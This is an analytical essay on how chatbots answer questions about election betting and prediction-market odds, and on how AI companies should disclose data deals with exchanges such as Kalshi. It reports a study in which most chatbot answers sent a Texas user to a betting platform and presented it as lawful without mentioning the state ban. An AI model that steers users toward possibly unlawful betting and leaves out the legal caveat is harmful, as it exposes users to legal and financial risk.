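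Researchers tested free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, ten times each. In one conversation, they asked whether betting on elections was legal in Texas. In another, the user said they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race, and asked for the current odds and where to place the bet. The researchers read and coded every answer by hand.

Every chatbot mentioned the Texas ban when asked about it directly. But 48 of the 50 answers to the would-be bettor directed them to a prediction market, and fewer than half mentioned the ban. In 37 answers, the chatbot presented the platform as a lawful way to bet, sometimes with a caveat.

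The 48 out of 50 result is less surprising than it sounds, because the user had asked where to bet. The test doesn't show that chatbots steer people towards betting when they only want to know who is likely to win. Repeating one prompt ten times shows how consistent each chatbot is, but not how it would respond to other wordings or in other states.

The 37 answers are also not necessarily legal errors. The federal regulator claims sole authority over these markets, several states disagree, and appeals courts have reached different conclusions about sports contracts. Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the Texas ban should be presumed to apply until a court rules otherwise. A careful answer would explain this dispute before naming a platform, because a user who has already followed the link may never ask a follow-up question.

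For someone who asks only about A's chances, the model can name the exchange as its source without explaining how to place a bet.

### Whether to quote odds at all

Some journalists would leave out the odds. In CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), G. Elliott Morris of FiftyPlusOne calls it "incredibly irresponsible" to treat market prices as true probabilities. Nathaniel Rakich, managing editor of the election news site Votebeat, objects that a price reflects the conventional wisdom of "the type of people who put bets on elections", who don't represent voters. He also warns that readers who see a 70% chance "round that up to a hundred".

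Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about prediction markets, disagrees. In an interview with CJR, he argued that prices deserve a place in journalism, with caveats, because they add up-to-date information to traditional forecasts and can renew interest in reporting. A CNN spokesperson similarly told the media newsletter Status that odds complement polling and other reporting without replacing them.

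Rakich's point about who bets is the weaker of his two objections, because a market can forecast well without a representative sample of bettors. Morris, whose own forecasts compete with the markets', mainly objects to uncritical use of the odds, though he also wants to give them less prominence on his own site.

Rounding is the more serious problem, as the Brier score shows. Suppose A has a 70% chance. A reader who believes 70% will have an average score of 0.21, and one who knows nothing and assumes 50% will score 0.25. A reader who rounds 70% up to certainty will score 0.30, which is worse than having no forecast at all. The same is true whenever the actual chance is between 50% and 75%, which is where prices in close races usually are.

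Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In a 2020 paper that Vincent cites, Sean Westwood and two colleagues found that probability forecasts made people more certain about an election's result, confused many of them and reduced turnout.

Readers can round a 70% chance up to a certainty, but they can do that with any forecast, including one based on polls. Replacing "70%" with "likely" or "favoured" probably wouldn't help, since readers can round those words up too. It might help to state the other outcome as well. "A has a 70% chance of winning, so A would lose about three times in ten" is harder to mistake for a promise.

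A television network shows odds to viewers who may only have wanted the news, but someone who asks a chatbot "Will A win?" has asked for a forecast. Leaving out the odds from a heavily traded market would withhold some of the best evidence available. If the user instead asks about the candidates' plans for the city's buses, the model has no reason to mention the odds.

PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for Back-to-School, Football, Midterm Elections and More* (2026) lists prediction markets among the recent additions to the Associated Press's stylebook, whose rules many American newsrooms follow. AP's older practice of reporting victory claims as claims rather than facts is a good model for how an answer should present a campaign's private polls.

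### When the AI company has a deal with the market

Google, Perplexity and Grok have announced data partnerships with Kalshi or Polymarket. A partnership could affect whether an answer includes odds and which exchange they come from, though it doesn't make a price less accurate.

News organisations have the same conflict of interest. Status notes that most outlets didn't quote these odds before they signed deals, which suggests that their editors hadn't found them especially informative. It also cites a Business Insider report that Kalshi's deals with CNN and CNBC involve payment. Vincent calls such arrangements "paid sourcing" and argues that news organisations should be open with their audiences about them.

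AI companies should meet the same standard. The label on ChatGPT's World Cup odds named Kalshi, but users couldn't tell from it whether anyone had paid for the placement. A fuller label might read: "Kalshi supplies this price under an agreement with the company that runs this chatbot. Neither company pays the other." If there is a payment, the label should name the payer.

The model may have finished training before the company signed the deal, so the software that inserts the price should add this notice automatically instead of relying on the model to provide it. The software should also add it when the price reaches the model indirectly, such as through a CNBC article that quotes Kalshi.

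The Princeton results suggest that partnerships are not the main reason chatbots send people to these markets. Anthropic isn't among the partners that Prem and Kshirsagar list, but 48 of the 50 answers directed the user to a platform, so at least eight of Claude's ten must have done so. A better test for favouritism would use events that both a partner and a rival exchange cover, and count how often the chatbot quotes each.

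AP supplies Kalshi with its vote counts and race calls, according to Mediaite's *AP Announces It’s Teaming Up With Prediction Market Site Kalshi*. An AP article about Kalshi's business should disclose this arrangement, and a model that relies on the article should repeat the disclosure. AP's call of the runoff hardly needs the same disclosure, since selling the results gives AP no obvious reason to favour either candidate.

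Readers can learn about a conflict of interest from a notice, but they can't learn from it what the answer left out. If a partner exchange prices A at 62 cents and an equally busy rival prices it at 55 on the same terms, the model should give both prices.
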